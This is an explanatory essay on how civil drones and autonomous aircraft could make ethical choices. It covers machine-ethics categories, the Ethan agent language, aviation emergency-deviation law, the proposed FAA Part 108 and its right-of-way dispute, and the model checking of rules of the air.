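# Ethical reasoning in civil drones and autonomous aircraft: design, verification and certification

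## Why an unmanned aircraft may need to make ethical choices

An unmanned aircraft, or drone, is an aircraft with no pilot on board. A remote pilot, the aircraft's own software, or both may fly it. Civil operators want to use drones for disaster response, infrastructure inspection, environmental monitoring and transport, often beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the operator cannot see the aircraft. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has until 7 December 2026 to issue a final rule for routine BVLOS flights, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026).

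Unmanned aircraft are entering a system that developed around human pilots. Pilots follow the rules of the air, the legal rules of conduct in flight such as right of way, minimum distances and clearances. They also practise airmanship, the good conduct that the written rules do not specify. Civil aviation also assumes that a pilot will set a rule aside when a life depends on it, and aviation law gives pilots some authority to do so. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues call such assumptions unavoidable in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances* (2013), because it is extremely difficult to predict what a human being will do.

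Software does not warrant the same trust. A program turns right to avoid a collision because a programmer wrote that rule into it, and it will keep turning right even when this no longer helps, unless someone also programmed an alternative. Dennis and colleagues worked out an example with advice from a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. An unmanned aircraft in cruise meets another aircraft head-on and turns right, as the rules of the air require. The other aircraft, whose pilot may be malicious or merely badly trained, does not take the expected evasive action. If every manoeuvre in the program complies with the rules, the unmanned aircraft can only turn right again. A pilot would turn left, drop below the normal minimum height, or leave the area.

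Something has to replace the pilot's judgement at that moment: a person on the ground, a response that the designers fixed before the flight, or a program that compares the remaining options and the harm each might do. Software also has an advantage over a human pilot, because engineers can inspect a program and build it to a stated requirement. Dennis and colleagues suggest that some requirements could be ethical ones, for instance that the aircraft never does something dangerous while it has another option.

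### Remote control, automation and autonomy

How much an unmanned aircraft's on-board system must decide depends on how the aircraft is operated. Patchett, Jump and Fisher (2015), in *Safety and Certification of Unmanned Air Systems*, distinguish three arrangements. In manual piloting, the operator makes all key decisions from a ground station, over a link that must be fast, secure and reliable. In supervised operation, an on-board autopilot flies the aircraft under the operator's direction, without constant feedback to the ground. In autonomous operation, the operator sets high-level objectives and the on-board system makes most of the significant decisions.

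Regulators define autonomy differently. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), the basic European law on drone operations, defines an autonomous operation as one in which the remote pilot cannot intervene. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) bases its definition on what the aircraft can do. According to EASA's *What is the difference between autonomous and automatic drone?* (2020), an automatic drone flies a route that the operator set beforehand, and the remote pilot must take over if something happens that the drone wasn't programmed to handle. An autonomous drone copes with unforeseen emergencies by itself.

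These definitions can give different answers when a drone loses its radio link. Many drones fly home automatically when the link fails, and nobody can intervene while it is down. Yet under the United Kingdom Civil Aviation Authority's guidance, *GM1 Article 2(17) Definitions*, a pre-programmed emergency procedure of this kind does not make the operation autonomous. That may be sensible for classifying flights legally, but for the ethical question it matters more whether anyone can decide at the time. *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace* (2012), by the French aerospace researcher Thomas Dubot, gives a definition that fits this better. It covers any aircraft that must, at a given moment, manage its flight and make decisions without human intervention. An ordinary remotely piloted drone can meet this definition temporarily, for example during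 a two-minute loss of link.

A remote pilot is only a partial answer. Patchett and colleagues expect that, even with a working link, a pilot far from the aircraft will struggle to recognise a problem, find the right solution and send it up in time. They note that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for civil aviation, did not foresee fully autonomous operation at the time. EASA has since confirmed that European rules allow autonomous operations outside the lowest-risk category.

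### Four ways in which a machine can be ethical

Software can take over a morally significant decision without containing any moral concepts. Most writers on machine ethics still use the philosopher James Moor's classification of such machines. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) begins with ethical impact agents, whose actions have good or bad consequences whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. A drone that carries blood to a hospital along a fixed route would also be an ethical impact agent, since it could help a patient or injure someone by falling on them.

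Implicit ethical agents have ethical considerations built into their design, usually for safety or security. Moor gives the example of devices that warn pilots when they are approaching the ground or when another aircraft is on a collision course. A drone's automatic return-to-home function also fits this category. Its designers decided that a drone that loses contact should return rather than wander, and the drone carries out that decision without weighing any considerations.

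In Moor's account, an explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do when principles conflict. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, call a software system explicitly ethical if it considers right and wrong as part of making its decision, and implicitly ethical if it behaves acceptably because of its specification and design. Dennis and colleagues took the explicit approach in aviation with Ethan, a prototype programming language they built for the head-on encounter and two other emergencies.

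Ethan is a programming language for rational agents. A rational agent, or BDI agent, is a decision program made of beliefs (its information about itself and its surroundings, which may be wrong), desires (its long-term goals) and intentions (the goals it is currently pursuing). The agent makes the high-level decisions and passes them to conventional control software, which moves the control surfaces. This lets an engineer read which beliefs and goals led to each choice. The agent acts by selecting plans, which are courses of action open to the aircraft, such as a route or a landing site. In languages of this family, a programmer normally writes the plans beforehand, each with an event that triggers it and a condition that must hold.

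Ethan adds a way to choose a new plan when those plans run out. The agent records which plans it has already tried for the current goal. When none is left, it requests new ones from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate. An ethical concern is an outcome the aircraft should not bring about. The agent then chooses the least bad plan according to a ranking of those concerns. In the head-on encounter, it breaks the turn-right rule and goes left. The intruder matches the turn, so the agent tries the next option and returns to base. This was tested only in a prototype, with hard-coded stand-ins for the planner.

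A full ethical agent, Moor's last category, makes ethical judgements and has the features that people usually attribute to moral beings, such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. A human pilot is one example. Dennis and Fisher use a more practical test, which is whether an agent can decide its own criteria of right and wrong. They report that most experts think no existing computer system can do this to any meaningful extent. So if Ethan ranks damage to property as worse than injury to people, the fault lies with whoever wrote the ranking.

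The border between implicit and explicit agents is not sharp. A return-to-home routine that checks the battery and diverts to the nearer of two landing sites is still implicit. If the routine has twenty sites, a count of the people near each and an instruction to avoid people before property, it is harder to classify. Moor thought designers should aim for explicit agents, since full ones may never exist and designers who settled for implicit ones would be "content with too little". He did not write the scheme for regulators, and Czyszczoń (2025) asks what value it still has for them now that the European Union has its Artificial Intelligence Act.

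### Dubot's "dronoethics"

Before Ethan existed, Dubot had proposed "dronoethics", an applied ethics for unmanned aircraft. He started from the prevailing view that an unmanned aircraft should behave like a manned one, making the same choices as a pilot on board would. He derived five demands for this behaviour from the rules of the air: safety, respect for priority, continuous communication with air traffic services, predictability, and proper handling of emergencies.

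But he doubted that imitation was enough. He cited an estimate that only 30% of the regulations for manned aviation apply to unmanned aircraft as they stand, while another 54% may apply or need revision. The largest moral difference is what he called "sacrificability". Because nobody is on board, an operator or a program can deliberately crash the aircraft to spare people, which is hardly an option for an airliner.

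Dubot then drafted eight rules modelled on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The aircraft must not injure people, and it must use the functions it has for preventing injury. It must stay in contact and obey authorised personnel, unless that conflicts with the first rule. It must protect itself and other property, behave predictably and follow the traffic rules, but each of these duties gives way to more important ones. The remaining rules cover honest identification, the performance of the air traffic system as a whole, and a complete record of the aircraft's actions. Right of way comes fifth, so an aircraft following the list would break the right-of-way rule to save a life, much as a pilot would.

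He also offered a simpler set of three, which changes the order by putting obedience to authorised personnel first and the safety of people second. Dubot reasoned that the public might accept autonomous flight more readily if a human order could override any other decision. But the change has a serious drawback. If an operator orders the aircraft onto a course where its sensors show a collision, it should refuse under the longer list but comply under the shorter one.

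Neither list was a working program. Dubot planned to put his rules into formal logic but left open how they would be used. Engineers could use them to validate control algorithms before flight, which would make the aircraft implicitly ethical in Moor's terms, or install them as a software layer that takes part in the aircraft's decisions, which would make it explicitly ethical.

### The case for explicit reasoning, and the case against it

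The argument for the second course starts from the difficulty of foreseeing every situation. Dennis and Fisher hold that as computer systems move into more changeable surroundings, designers find it harder to settle the ethics of every possible action in advance. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, a survey of the field, agrees and adds that a system using rules chosen beforehand will struggle with novel situations. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that the values themselves may also change, and that systems need some way to keep up with them while operating.

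Emergency landings lend the argument some support. A conventional recovery system steers the aircraft to a predefined safe area, but Ortiz, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) argue in *Drones that Think on their Feet* that the area may no longer be safe when the aircraft arrives. For example, people may have walked into a field that was empty. Software that looks only for flat ground may also choose a lake. Their alternative uses a large vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text. Conventional software finds flat surfaces below the drone and sends up to five pictures of them to the model, which ranks the surfaces by flatness and visible hazards. The drone flies to the highest-ranked surface, the model checks a close-up for new dangers, and a conventional controller handles the descent.

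Ortiz and colleagues report safe landings with acceptable delays, but they flew only in a simulated city and assumed that the camera, the laser scanner and the actuators all worked. They did not let the model control the aircraft directly, because its errors, inconsistencies or delays could be catastrophic. They describe the alternative, a wholly hand-engineered system, as predictable but brittle.

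The experiment is evidence for having the aircraft choose at the time of the emergency, but not that the choice has to involve a representation of right and wrong. The model follows instructions about flat ground and hazards, and has no ranking of harms that anyone could inspect. A separate argument for an explicit ranking is that it lets an engineer or an authority read what the aircraft will put first when every option is bad.

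Opponents can answer that designers need to foresee only failures, which are far fewer than all possible situations, and specify a safe response to each: return home if the link fails, land if the battery runs low, cut the motors if the aircraft leaves its permitted area. Drastic responses are acceptable because no one is on board, and Patchett and colleagues remark that a designer might even plan for an unmanned aircraft to crash safely.

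This approach also suits the way authorities work. Certification is an authority's finding that a design meets the applicable requirements. Permission to operate is separate and covers a particular kind of flight in a particular place. Under the European regulation, low-risk flights in the "open" category need no prior permission. Flights in the "specific" category generally need an operational authorisation, based on the operator's assessment of the risks and the measures against them. Only the "certified" category, which includes carrying passengers, always requires certification of the aircraft and its operator.

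To have a design certified, its makers must show that probable failures will not have unacceptable consequences. Patchett and colleagues describe the usual analysis, in which engineers ask of each function whether the system might perform it when it should not, fail to perform it when it should, or perform it wrongly. These questions are easy to answer for "return home when the link fails", but for "choose the least harmful place to come down", someone must first define the right choice. Authorities have little experience of this because in manned aircraft the pilot makes such choices, and they fall outside the certification of the machine. EASA also holds that autonomous drones need more verification than its open category provides for, so it excludes them from that category, while allowing automatic drones in every category.

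However, that simplicity depends on a remote pilot. EASA accepts automatic drones on the understanding that the pilot will step in when something unforeseen happens. The case for explicit reasoning begins when the pilot cannot do so.

A second objection is that explicit reasoning can go wrong in ways that are hard to spot. Nallur discusses a humanoid robot whose software predicted the results of its actions and heavily penalized actions that broke Asimov's laws. He warns that a single typing error in the penalties could reverse the robot's priorities. A typing error in a return-to-home routine can also be dangerous, but a test flight would probably reveal it, while reversed priorities show up only when the priorities conflict.

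Dennis and Fisher describe a more troubling case from their own work, which involved no typing error. They programmed a smart home to apply the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids, among other things, using a bad consequence as the means to a good one. During a fire in the dark, people needed light to get out. The developers had given "lights on" a value of −1, because it used electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. Because the lights counted as a small harm that served as a means to the rescue, the program ruled the action out and did not evacuate the house. Although the model looked straightforward, the developers could not at first agree on how to repair it.

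The episode illustrates the difference between verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification is the right one. The smart home would have passed verification because it followed its specification, but the specification was wrong. Model checking is a powerful verification method that automatically searches every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, to see whether a stated property always holds. Testing only samples those runs. But model checking tests only the properties that people specify, so somebody has to think of checking whether the house always evacuates people in a fire.

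Explicit reasoning also requires foresight. Dennis and colleagues assumed that the designer knows every context the aircraft might encounter, and they wrote out the concerns for each phase of flight by hand. Nallur objects to a later version of the work on the grounds that this assumption fails in open, changing surroundings. The agent can handle an unforeseen combination of circumstances, but only within a context that somebody foresaw.

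One aircraft can use both approaches. Ethan ordinarily uses fixed plans that comply with the rules of the air, and it starts the ethical comparison only when none of them is available or working. Under this design, the remaining disagreement is whether the aircraft should then fall back on one last fixed response, such as descending where it is, or compare the harms and choose.

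## What aviation law allows when rules and safety conflict

Aviation law lets a pilot break a flight rule when an emergency requires it. The main US provision is *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, published in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online version of its regulations. It makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and gives them final authority over its operation. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in the same part of the regulations "to the extent required to meet that emergency". A pilot who does so must send a written report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) if the agency asks for one.

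In the head-on encounter that Dennis and colleagues used to test Ethan, a pilot whose right turn has failed may lawfully turn left or drop below the normal minimum height. A pilot who descends must climb back once the other aircraft has passed, because the emergency no longer requires low flight. A pilot who was only running late could not use the emergency provision.

The text doesn't list the qualifying emergencies or rank the rules by importance. The pilot judges both in the air, and the FAA can review that judgement later. A person can work with such an open standard because they can recognise an emergency that nobody described beforehand. The standard is much harder to write into a program, which needs a test for "emergency" and another for "required".

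A clearance is an air traffic controller's authorisation to fly in a particular way, for instance along a given route at a given height. According to the FAA's manual for pilots, the *AIM* (2015), a pilot who uses emergency authority to depart from a clearance must notify air traffic control as soon as possible and obtain an amended one. Controllers need to know quickly because they separate other aircraft on the assumption that everyone is following their clearances. An unmanned aircraft that deviated on its own would therefore need a way to tell controllers what it was doing, or a person on the ground who could tell them.

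The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) sets out Europe's common rules of the air, known as SERA. SERA.2010 makes the pilot in command responsible for following the rules, whether or not he or she is handling the controls, but permits a departure from them when circumstances make it absolutely necessary in the interests of safety. SERA.2015 gives that pilot final authority over the aircraft while in command. The regulation is still in force, and its current consolidated version dates from 1 May 2025.

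Some European operating rules also impose a duty to act. The United Kingdom has kept a version of the rules for specialised flying, such as aerial surveying. Under the UK CAA's *SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority*, a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate decision and action must take any action he or she considers necessary, and may deviate from rules, procedures and methods in the interest of safety. This wording relies on the pilot's opinion of what is necessary, whereas the American provision refers to what the emergency requires. The difference may rarely matter to a pilot, but it matters a lot to an engineer, because a program has no judgement beyond the test someone wrote into it.

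Remote pilots of small drones have almost the same power to break rules in an emergency as pilots on board. Part 107 of the American regulations covers drones under 55 pounds (25 kilograms), which must normally stay within the remote pilot's sight. Under the eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency*, the remote pilot in command may deviate from any rule of that part as far as needed to meet an emergency, and must report the deviation in writing on request. For example, a remote pilot may climb above the usual height limit to avoid a paraglider coming up the slope towards the drone.

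Both American provisions allow deviation only from the rules of "this part", meaning Part 91 for one and Part 107 for the other. A new set of rules for more autonomous drones would need its own emergency provision or an explicit link to one of these.

### Who holds the power when nobody can act in time

All of these texts give the power to a person. *Legal Briefing*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), which represents American private pilots, bases the legal authority to act in an emergency on the concept of the pilot in command. This person is responsible for the flight, decides whether to break the rule and explains the decision afterwards. With an unmanned aircraft, these three functions may not all fall to the same person.

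The same person can decide to break a rule and report it afterwards as long as the link works and there is time to think. If a drone signals a failing motor but can stay airborne for another three minutes, the remote pilot can choose a landing site, order the aircraft across a boundary it would not normally cross, and write the report. It makes no legal difference that software moves the controls.

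The difficulty begins when the aircraft has to move before the remote pilot can understand the situation. Before the FAA (2016) issued Part 107, several organisations asked it to let a chain of observers watch a drone that the remote pilot could not see. The agency refused because of the time an observer would need to describe a hazard and the pilot would need to work out a manoeuvre from the description. If a delay of a few seconds is hazardous, a remote pilot who must interpret a warning on a screen and send a command back over a radio link may also respond too late.

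One could argue that the remote pilot still makes the deviation, through the software. Aviation law gives this some support because it separates command from handling the controls. The FAA does not require the remote pilot in command of a small drone to be the person at the controls, and SERA.2010 makes the same separation for pilots generally. If a commander can deviate from a rule while someone else handles the controls, perhaps the commander can also do so through a program.

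But a commander can give orders to a person at the controls and correct what that person does. Here the software acts first, and the remote pilot learns of the deviation when it is already under way or over. The pilot chose to launch this aircraft with this software, which is a good reason to hold the pilot or the operator responsible for the result. But that choice doesn't mean the pilot judged this particular emergency and found a deviation necessary, as the provisions require. On a strict reading, nobody used the power to deviate, and the aircraft broke a rule. The provisions don't specify which reading is right.

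An operator can also make the manoeuvre lawful by obtaining permission beforehand. Under Part 107 an operator can apply for a certificate of waiver, which the FAA grants if the operator shows that a flight outside the normal rule can be conducted safely. Emergency authority, by contrast, lets a person act first and justify the action later. The waiver suits software better in one respect, because engineers write the software's conditions for breaking a rule before take-off, and an authority can read them. An approved response to a lost link would then count as compliance, and nobody would need to claim an emergency.

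But advance permission covers only the situations the applicant described, and emergency authority exists largely for situations that the applicant did not describe. A regulator could approve a general method of choosing, such as Ethan's ranking of ethical concerns, but it would then accept that the aircraft may break rules in ways that nobody has examined individually.

### Autonomous flight in European and international rules

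European law comes closest to dealing with a flight that no pilot can influence. Regulation 2019/947, which has applied since 31 December 2020, defines an operation as autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene, regardless of how capable the drone's software is.

Autonomous operations are allowed only in the specific and certified categories. In the open category, the drone must weigh less than 25 kilograms, normally remain in the remote pilot's sight and stay within 120 metres of the ground. It may not fly over crowds, carry dangerous goods or drop material. Most beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) flights exceed these limits and belong to the specific category.

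For a flight in the specific category, the operator must normally designate a remote pilot. If the operation is autonomous, the operator must instead ensure that its procedures properly allocate the pilot's responsibilities and tasks for every phase of the flight. Those tasks include avoiding any risk of collision with crewed aircraft and ending the flight when continuing it may endanger other aircraft, people or property.

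This is a sensible answer to who is accountable, because an operator can't leave the pilot's duties unassigned just because there is no pilot. It is less helpful on deviation from the rules, because SERA gives that power to the pilot in command, and an autonomous operation may have nobody who is in command in practice. An operator can assign collision avoidance to its software, but it can't exempt that software from the rules of the air on its own authority.

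International standards stay closer to the traditional arrangement. Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, which contains ICAO's rules of the air, has included provisions for remotely piloted aircraft since November 2012. It defines a remote pilot as a person to whom the operator assigns duties essential to the flight and who handles the controls as appropriate. SERA.2010 took its wording on the pilot in command's duties and emergency power from Annex 2. ICAO added a remote pilot licence to its licensing standards in November 2022. These provisions suit aircraft that a person flies remotely, but they have no obvious place for aircraft that must make decisions on their own.

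### The human roles in the proposed Part 108

The United States is about to move further from the traditional arrangement. On 7 August 2025, the FAA (2025) published its proposal for a new Part 108, intended to make BVLOS flights routine for purposes such as package delivery, agriculture and surveying. The agency had missed Congress's September 2024 deadline for the proposal. Congress also required a final rule within 16 months of the proposal's publication, which meant by 7 December 2026. On 3 December 2026, the final rule was still under review at the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that examines new federal regulations. The office received it on 10 July, according to AVweb. The terms described below are from the proposal and may change in the final rule.

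The drones could be much larger than Part 107 allows. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* gives a limit of 1,320 pounds (about 600 kilograms) including the load, and a maximum height of 400 feet (about 120 metres). The operator would need the FAA to approve the area of operation, and would have to show adequate radio coverage and have procedures for when contact is lost.

Two people would take over the work of the remote pilot. An operations supervisor would be responsible for overall safety and security, including staff training and regulatory compliance. A flight coordinator would oversee the aircraft directly and intervene if necessary to keep conditions safe. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate. Autonomy Global's *The Fine Print of Part 108* describes the effect as a move from pilots to companies, since each operator would define its own training.

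The FAA's reason for dropping the certificate is the aircraft's autonomy. In a passage of its proposal quoted by DroneXL (2025), the agency contrasts crewed aircraft, whose pilots are responsible for safety from the flight deck, with drones, whose growing autonomy is changing the pilot's role. DroneXL expects the person supervising a flight to have very little or no involvement in it. *Part 108*, by the engineering firm Woolpert, similarly describes a simplified interface that requires only minimal input from the flight coordinator. Because the coordinator could still intervene, most of these flights would not be autonomous operations under the European definition, however little the coordinator did.

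A coordinator might also be watching several aircraft. Part 107 forbids a person to act as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022), while under Part 108 the FAA would consider, case by case, proposals to fly several. Patchett and colleagues' doubts about a distant pilot's reaction time apply more strongly to someone who is watching eight delivery drones and has no control stick. The training company Drone U, in its *Part 108*, asks the FAA to keep a manual override for pilots or supervisors when conditions deteriorate. An override would help when there are minutes to spare but could do little in a head-on encounter.

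The proposal also assigns a pilot in command's authority and work to different roles. According to the training company Pilot Institute, the operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the operator's unmanned aircraft, which is nearly the language of § 91.3. But the supervisor doesn't engage with the aircraft during a flight. The flight coordinator does, and has "tactical oversight" in a role Pilot Institute compares to that of a traditional pilot in command.

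In a crewed aircraft, the person with final authority sees the emergency. Under Part 108, the supervisor might be in a meeting while the coordinator watches a drone lose height over a town, and the drone's software might already have chosen where to come down. The FAA's fact sheet says that coordinators may intervene, but it doesn't mention a power to break a flight rule while intervening. The final rule would be much clearer if it named who holds that power and stated whether an aircraft may act for that person when they can't respond.

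Under the existing provisions, a pilot explains a deviation when the FAA asks. Part 108 operators would also have to report certain events unprompted, including unplanned landings, loss of control or communication, malfunctions that take the drone into an unauthorised area, and damage above $500. This is likely to give the FAA better statistics. But a report that a drone landed in a school field at 3 p.m. doesn't explain why it chose the field over the road beside it, and the coordinator may not know. That explanation has to come from the aircraft's own record of its reasons, which a rational agent can supply more readily than most software.

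### The right-of-way dispute

The most contested part of the proposal concerns who must give way when a drone and a crewed aircraft meet. At present the answer is simple. Under the eCFR's *§ 107.37 Operation near aircraft; right-of-way rules*, a small drone must yield to all other aircraft. Part 108 would reverse the starting point and give its drones priority over crewed aircraft. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) lists four exceptions, in which the drone would have to yield because the crewed aircraft is:

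- broadcasting its position through ADS-B Out, a transmitter that sends out an aircraft's location, or through another approved electronic conspicuity device;
- in Class B or Class C airspace, the controlled airspace around busier airports;
- taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport;
- over a Category 5 area, the densest of the proposal's five population categories.

A crop-spraying aeroplane over open farmland would therefore have priority if it carried a working transmitter, and would otherwise have to give way. The same would apply to a helicopter landing beside a road accident, since a road is not a heliport.

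More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the proposal addressed this change. The National Agricultural Aviation Association's *FAA Releases Proposed Rule for Drone BVLOS Operations* (2025) claims that many provisions "severely endanger low-altitude crewed aircraft". AOPA objects to giving drones priority over crop sprayers, medical helicopters and firefighting aircraft, and to letting drones fly out of their operators' sight without being able to detect aircraft that transmit no signal. Other commenters told the FAA that varying the rules by area would confuse pilots, and that pilots would find it hard in practice to yield to drones.

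The last point seems to me the weightiest, because a pilot can only give way to something that he or she can see.

The FAA noted in 2016 that a remote pilot would most likely spot a crewed aircraft before its pilot spotted the drone, because the crewed aircraft is larger. The FAA was assuming a small drone with a person watching it. Part 108 drones could be larger and would have to carry lights, which should make them easier to see, but many would still be small and fly close to the ground.

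The drone may be no better able to detect the other aircraft. The proposal requires drones to detect non-broadcasting aircraft only in Class B and C airspace and over Category 5 areas. Elsewhere, a drone might meet such an aircraft without detecting it. Ethical software couldn't help in that case, because even a program that ranks human life above the drone's right of way depends on detecting the aircraft. Where the drone does detect it, designers could have the drone turn away regardless of priority, as Dubot's view of unmanned aircraft as "sacrificable" would suggest.

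The FAA's main reply is that it considered requiring ADS-B Out on all crewed aircraft below 500 feet, but decided against proposing this because of the expense and burden for their owners. Many commenters favoured wider use of transmitters, and some called a mandate the only workable protection against collisions. A smaller group thought the drone industry should bear more of the cost and preferred to require detection equipment on drones. The FAA answered that this group had offered no solutions to the practical problems others had raised. Some commenters considered even the proposal's limited detection requirement too expensive and its safety value unproven.

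The FAA had earlier refused to extend the comment period, citing a deadline in an executive order, according to Mondaq (2026). But in January 2026 it reopened the period for 14 days. All seven of its new questions are about making crewed aircraft electronically detectable, including which portable devices exist, how soon others could reach the market and whether the ADS-B performance requirements should apply to them. None is about how drones might detect an aircraft without a transmitter. This suggests that the FAA is looking for a solution that relies on equipment aboard crewed aircraft, though it also said it would consider the comments it already had.

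Two of the questions are about devices that warn the pilot when they stop working. Under the proposal, a crewed aircraft flying over open country would lose its priority as soon as its transmitter failed. Without a warning, the pilot would still expect drones to yield, but a drone that relied on the signal would have no reason to turn.

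## Writing the rules of the air in a form a machine can check

Authorities write the rules of the air for people to read, but a model checker needs each rule as a formula with one exact meaning. Between 2011 and 2014, Matt Webster, Michael Fisher, Neil Cameron and Mike Jump, at the University of Liverpool and Daresbury Laboratory, translated a sample of British flight rules into such formulas and checked a simulated unmanned aircraft against them.

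They reasoned that authorities already know how to certify an airframe and an autopilot, but not software that takes over the pilot's decisions. Pilots are supposed to follow the rules of the air, so evidence that the software does too would support an application for certification, though it would not be enough by itself.

*Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Webster, Fisher and colleagues, 2011) starts with three rules from a British text of about 15,000 words. Aircraft that meet head-on must each turn right, aircraft near an aerodrome must make their turns to the left unless told otherwise, and no aircraft may taxi without permission. The team chose fairly clear rules that didn't mention specific heights or distances. They also wanted rules that might conflict, as the first two do when aircraft meet head-on near an aerodrome.

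### The simulated aircraft

*Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*, by Webster, Cameron and colleagues, was the last and fullest study, and raised the number of properties to twenty-three. Its aircraft, VEC123, existed only in a flight simulator. A rational agent called the Executive commanded it through eleven flight phases, from waiting at the ramp to taxiing in at the destination, including one called "emergency avoid". As with Ethan, conventional control software carried out the agent's decisions.

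The Executive got its information from seven subsystems: the air traffic control radio, the detect-and-avoid sensor, reports on weather and closed airspace, the fuel gauge, navigation, the route planner and a monitor of the vehicle's health. It polled them, checking each in turn for new information. This kept the subsystems from flooding it with messages and reduced the number of situations the model checker had to search.

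The team wrote the Executive in Gwendolen, a programming language for rational agents, and checked it with Agent JPF, a tool based on NASA's model checker for Java programs. Agent JPF runs the program itself and explores both paths wherever two things could happen next, so engineers don't have to build a separate model that might not match the program. But Agent JPF is slow. In the 2011 study it took minutes or hours to check a rule, while a simpler model checker took milliseconds on a simpler program.

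### "Always", "eventually" and "believes"

The formulas use linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The team extended it with operators for the agent's beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. Three operators do most of the work:

- □p, read "always p": p is true now and at every later moment.
- ◇p, read "eventually p": p is true now or at some later moment.
- B p, read "the agent believes p": p is among the items of information that the program currently holds.

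The other symbols are → for "if … then", ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or".

To translate the head-on rule, the team first replaced its trigger, two aircraft approaching "head-on, or approximately so" with a danger of collision, by a single belief that there is an intruder. The detect-and-avoid sensor supplies that belief. They then replaced the required response, a turn to the right, by the emergency-avoid phase. The result is:

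> □ ( B intruder → ◇ B emergencyAvoid )

In words, whenever the Executive believes there is an intruder aircraft, it will eventually believe that it is in the emergency-avoid phase.

The formula uses "eventually" without a deadline, so it is satisfied whether the aircraft starts to avoid the intruder after one second or after a minute. In a head-on encounter, a minute may be too late. Webster and colleagues mention model checkers that can handle limits such as "within 5 seconds", but they did not use one here.

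The later version of the rule also omits the direction of the turn. The 2011 study included it in a formula that required the agent to believe its direction was to the right whenever it believed an object was approaching. In the later design, the route planner chooses the direction once the Executive has entered the emergency-avoid phase. The proof covers only the Executive, and the team assumed that the planner would send the aircraft to the right. If a programming error made the planner send it left, the model checker would still report that the head-on rule holds.

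The same formula also stands for two other legal requirements. One requires the commander to do everything possible to avoid a collision, even when flying under an air traffic control clearance. The other forbids flying so close to another aircraft that it creates a danger of collision. A lawyer would regard these as three separate duties, since a pilot could turn right as the first requires and still breach the third by turning too late. One formula can cover all three because the Executive has only one response to an intruder. Webster and colleagues justify each translation by the design of the rest of the aircraft, so each is valid only while that design stays the same.

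### What a proof about beliefs is worth

Every part of the head-on formula is about what the Executive believes. Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2018) defend this deliberate choice in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems*. They replace the conventional safety property □¬bad, meaning that nothing bad ever happens, with □B¬bad, meaning that the agent always believes that nothing bad is happening. Proving the conventional property requires a model of the physical world, which can contain assumptions that neither its users nor its modellers notice. A proof about the agent's beliefs can instead cover every combination of inputs the agent might receive, without assuming which of them are true.

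There is a good case for this when the agent replaces a pilot, because we also judge pilots by what they did with the information they had. But the proof doesn't show how often that information is wrong. In the technical report *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues gave the aircraft a sensor that recognised an approaching object 95% of the time, then used a probabilistic model checker to calculate how often the aircraft would respond as it should. It did so on only 87% of the paths through the model. The figure is probably lower than 95% because the rule must always hold, so if the sensor has to detect an object several times along a path, a single miss breaks the rule for the whole path.

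This kind of calculation may be more useful for certification than the original proof because it shows how a sensor's errors affect the aircraft's behaviour. The requirements for aircraft tie the acceptable probability of a failure to the severity of its consequences.

### Airmanship as a list of requirements

Eight of the twenty-three properties come from the rules of the air. The other fifteen come from airmanship, which has no official text, so the team interviewed experts and wrote down what they expected of a competent pilot. The team presents the list as a sample.

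Seven of these requirements concern paying attention: to air traffic control, other aircraft, the surroundings, fuel, position, the planned route and the condition of the aircraft. For fuel, the formula is:

> □ ◇ B polled(fuel)

The formula means that the Executive will poll the fuel subsystem again, however far the flight has progressed. This is a reasonable start, but a program that polled the fuel level and ignored the result would still satisfy the formula. Three further requirements make the Executive check its fuel before taxiing, cruising and approaching to land. Their formulas require only that it hold some belief about the fuel level at each point, so a belief that the tank is nearly empty would satisfy them.

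The team sometimes wrote a stronger version of a formula. For example, a pilot must replan a route when a notice closes part of the airspace. In the weaker formula, the Executive eventually believes it has diverted. In the stronger one, it asks the planner for a new route that takes account of the closure, receives one and orders the aircraft to fly it.

Other requirements were so obvious that no one would state them to a human being, but they had to be specified for software. For instance, the commander should stop trying to complete the mission once it is complete. A related requirement is that the Executive must keep the goal of completing the mission until it believes the mission is complete. Webster and colleagues call this relatively strict, because the Executive may not give up the goal even after concluding that it is impossible. I expect experienced pilots would reject this requirement,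 since good airmanship often involves abandoning a goal.

Airmanship also includes knowing when to break a rule. The 2011 study treats this as an unwritten "unless" in the rules: in situation A do B, unless B is likely to cause a serious problem. Suppose another aircraft approaches head-on and its left wing drops, which suggests it is about to turn left. If the unmanned aircraft turns right, as the rule requires, both will move to the same side. The team gave the agent extra plans so that it would turn left in this case, turn right if the other aircraft seemed to be turning right, and follow the ordinary rule if it couldn't tell.

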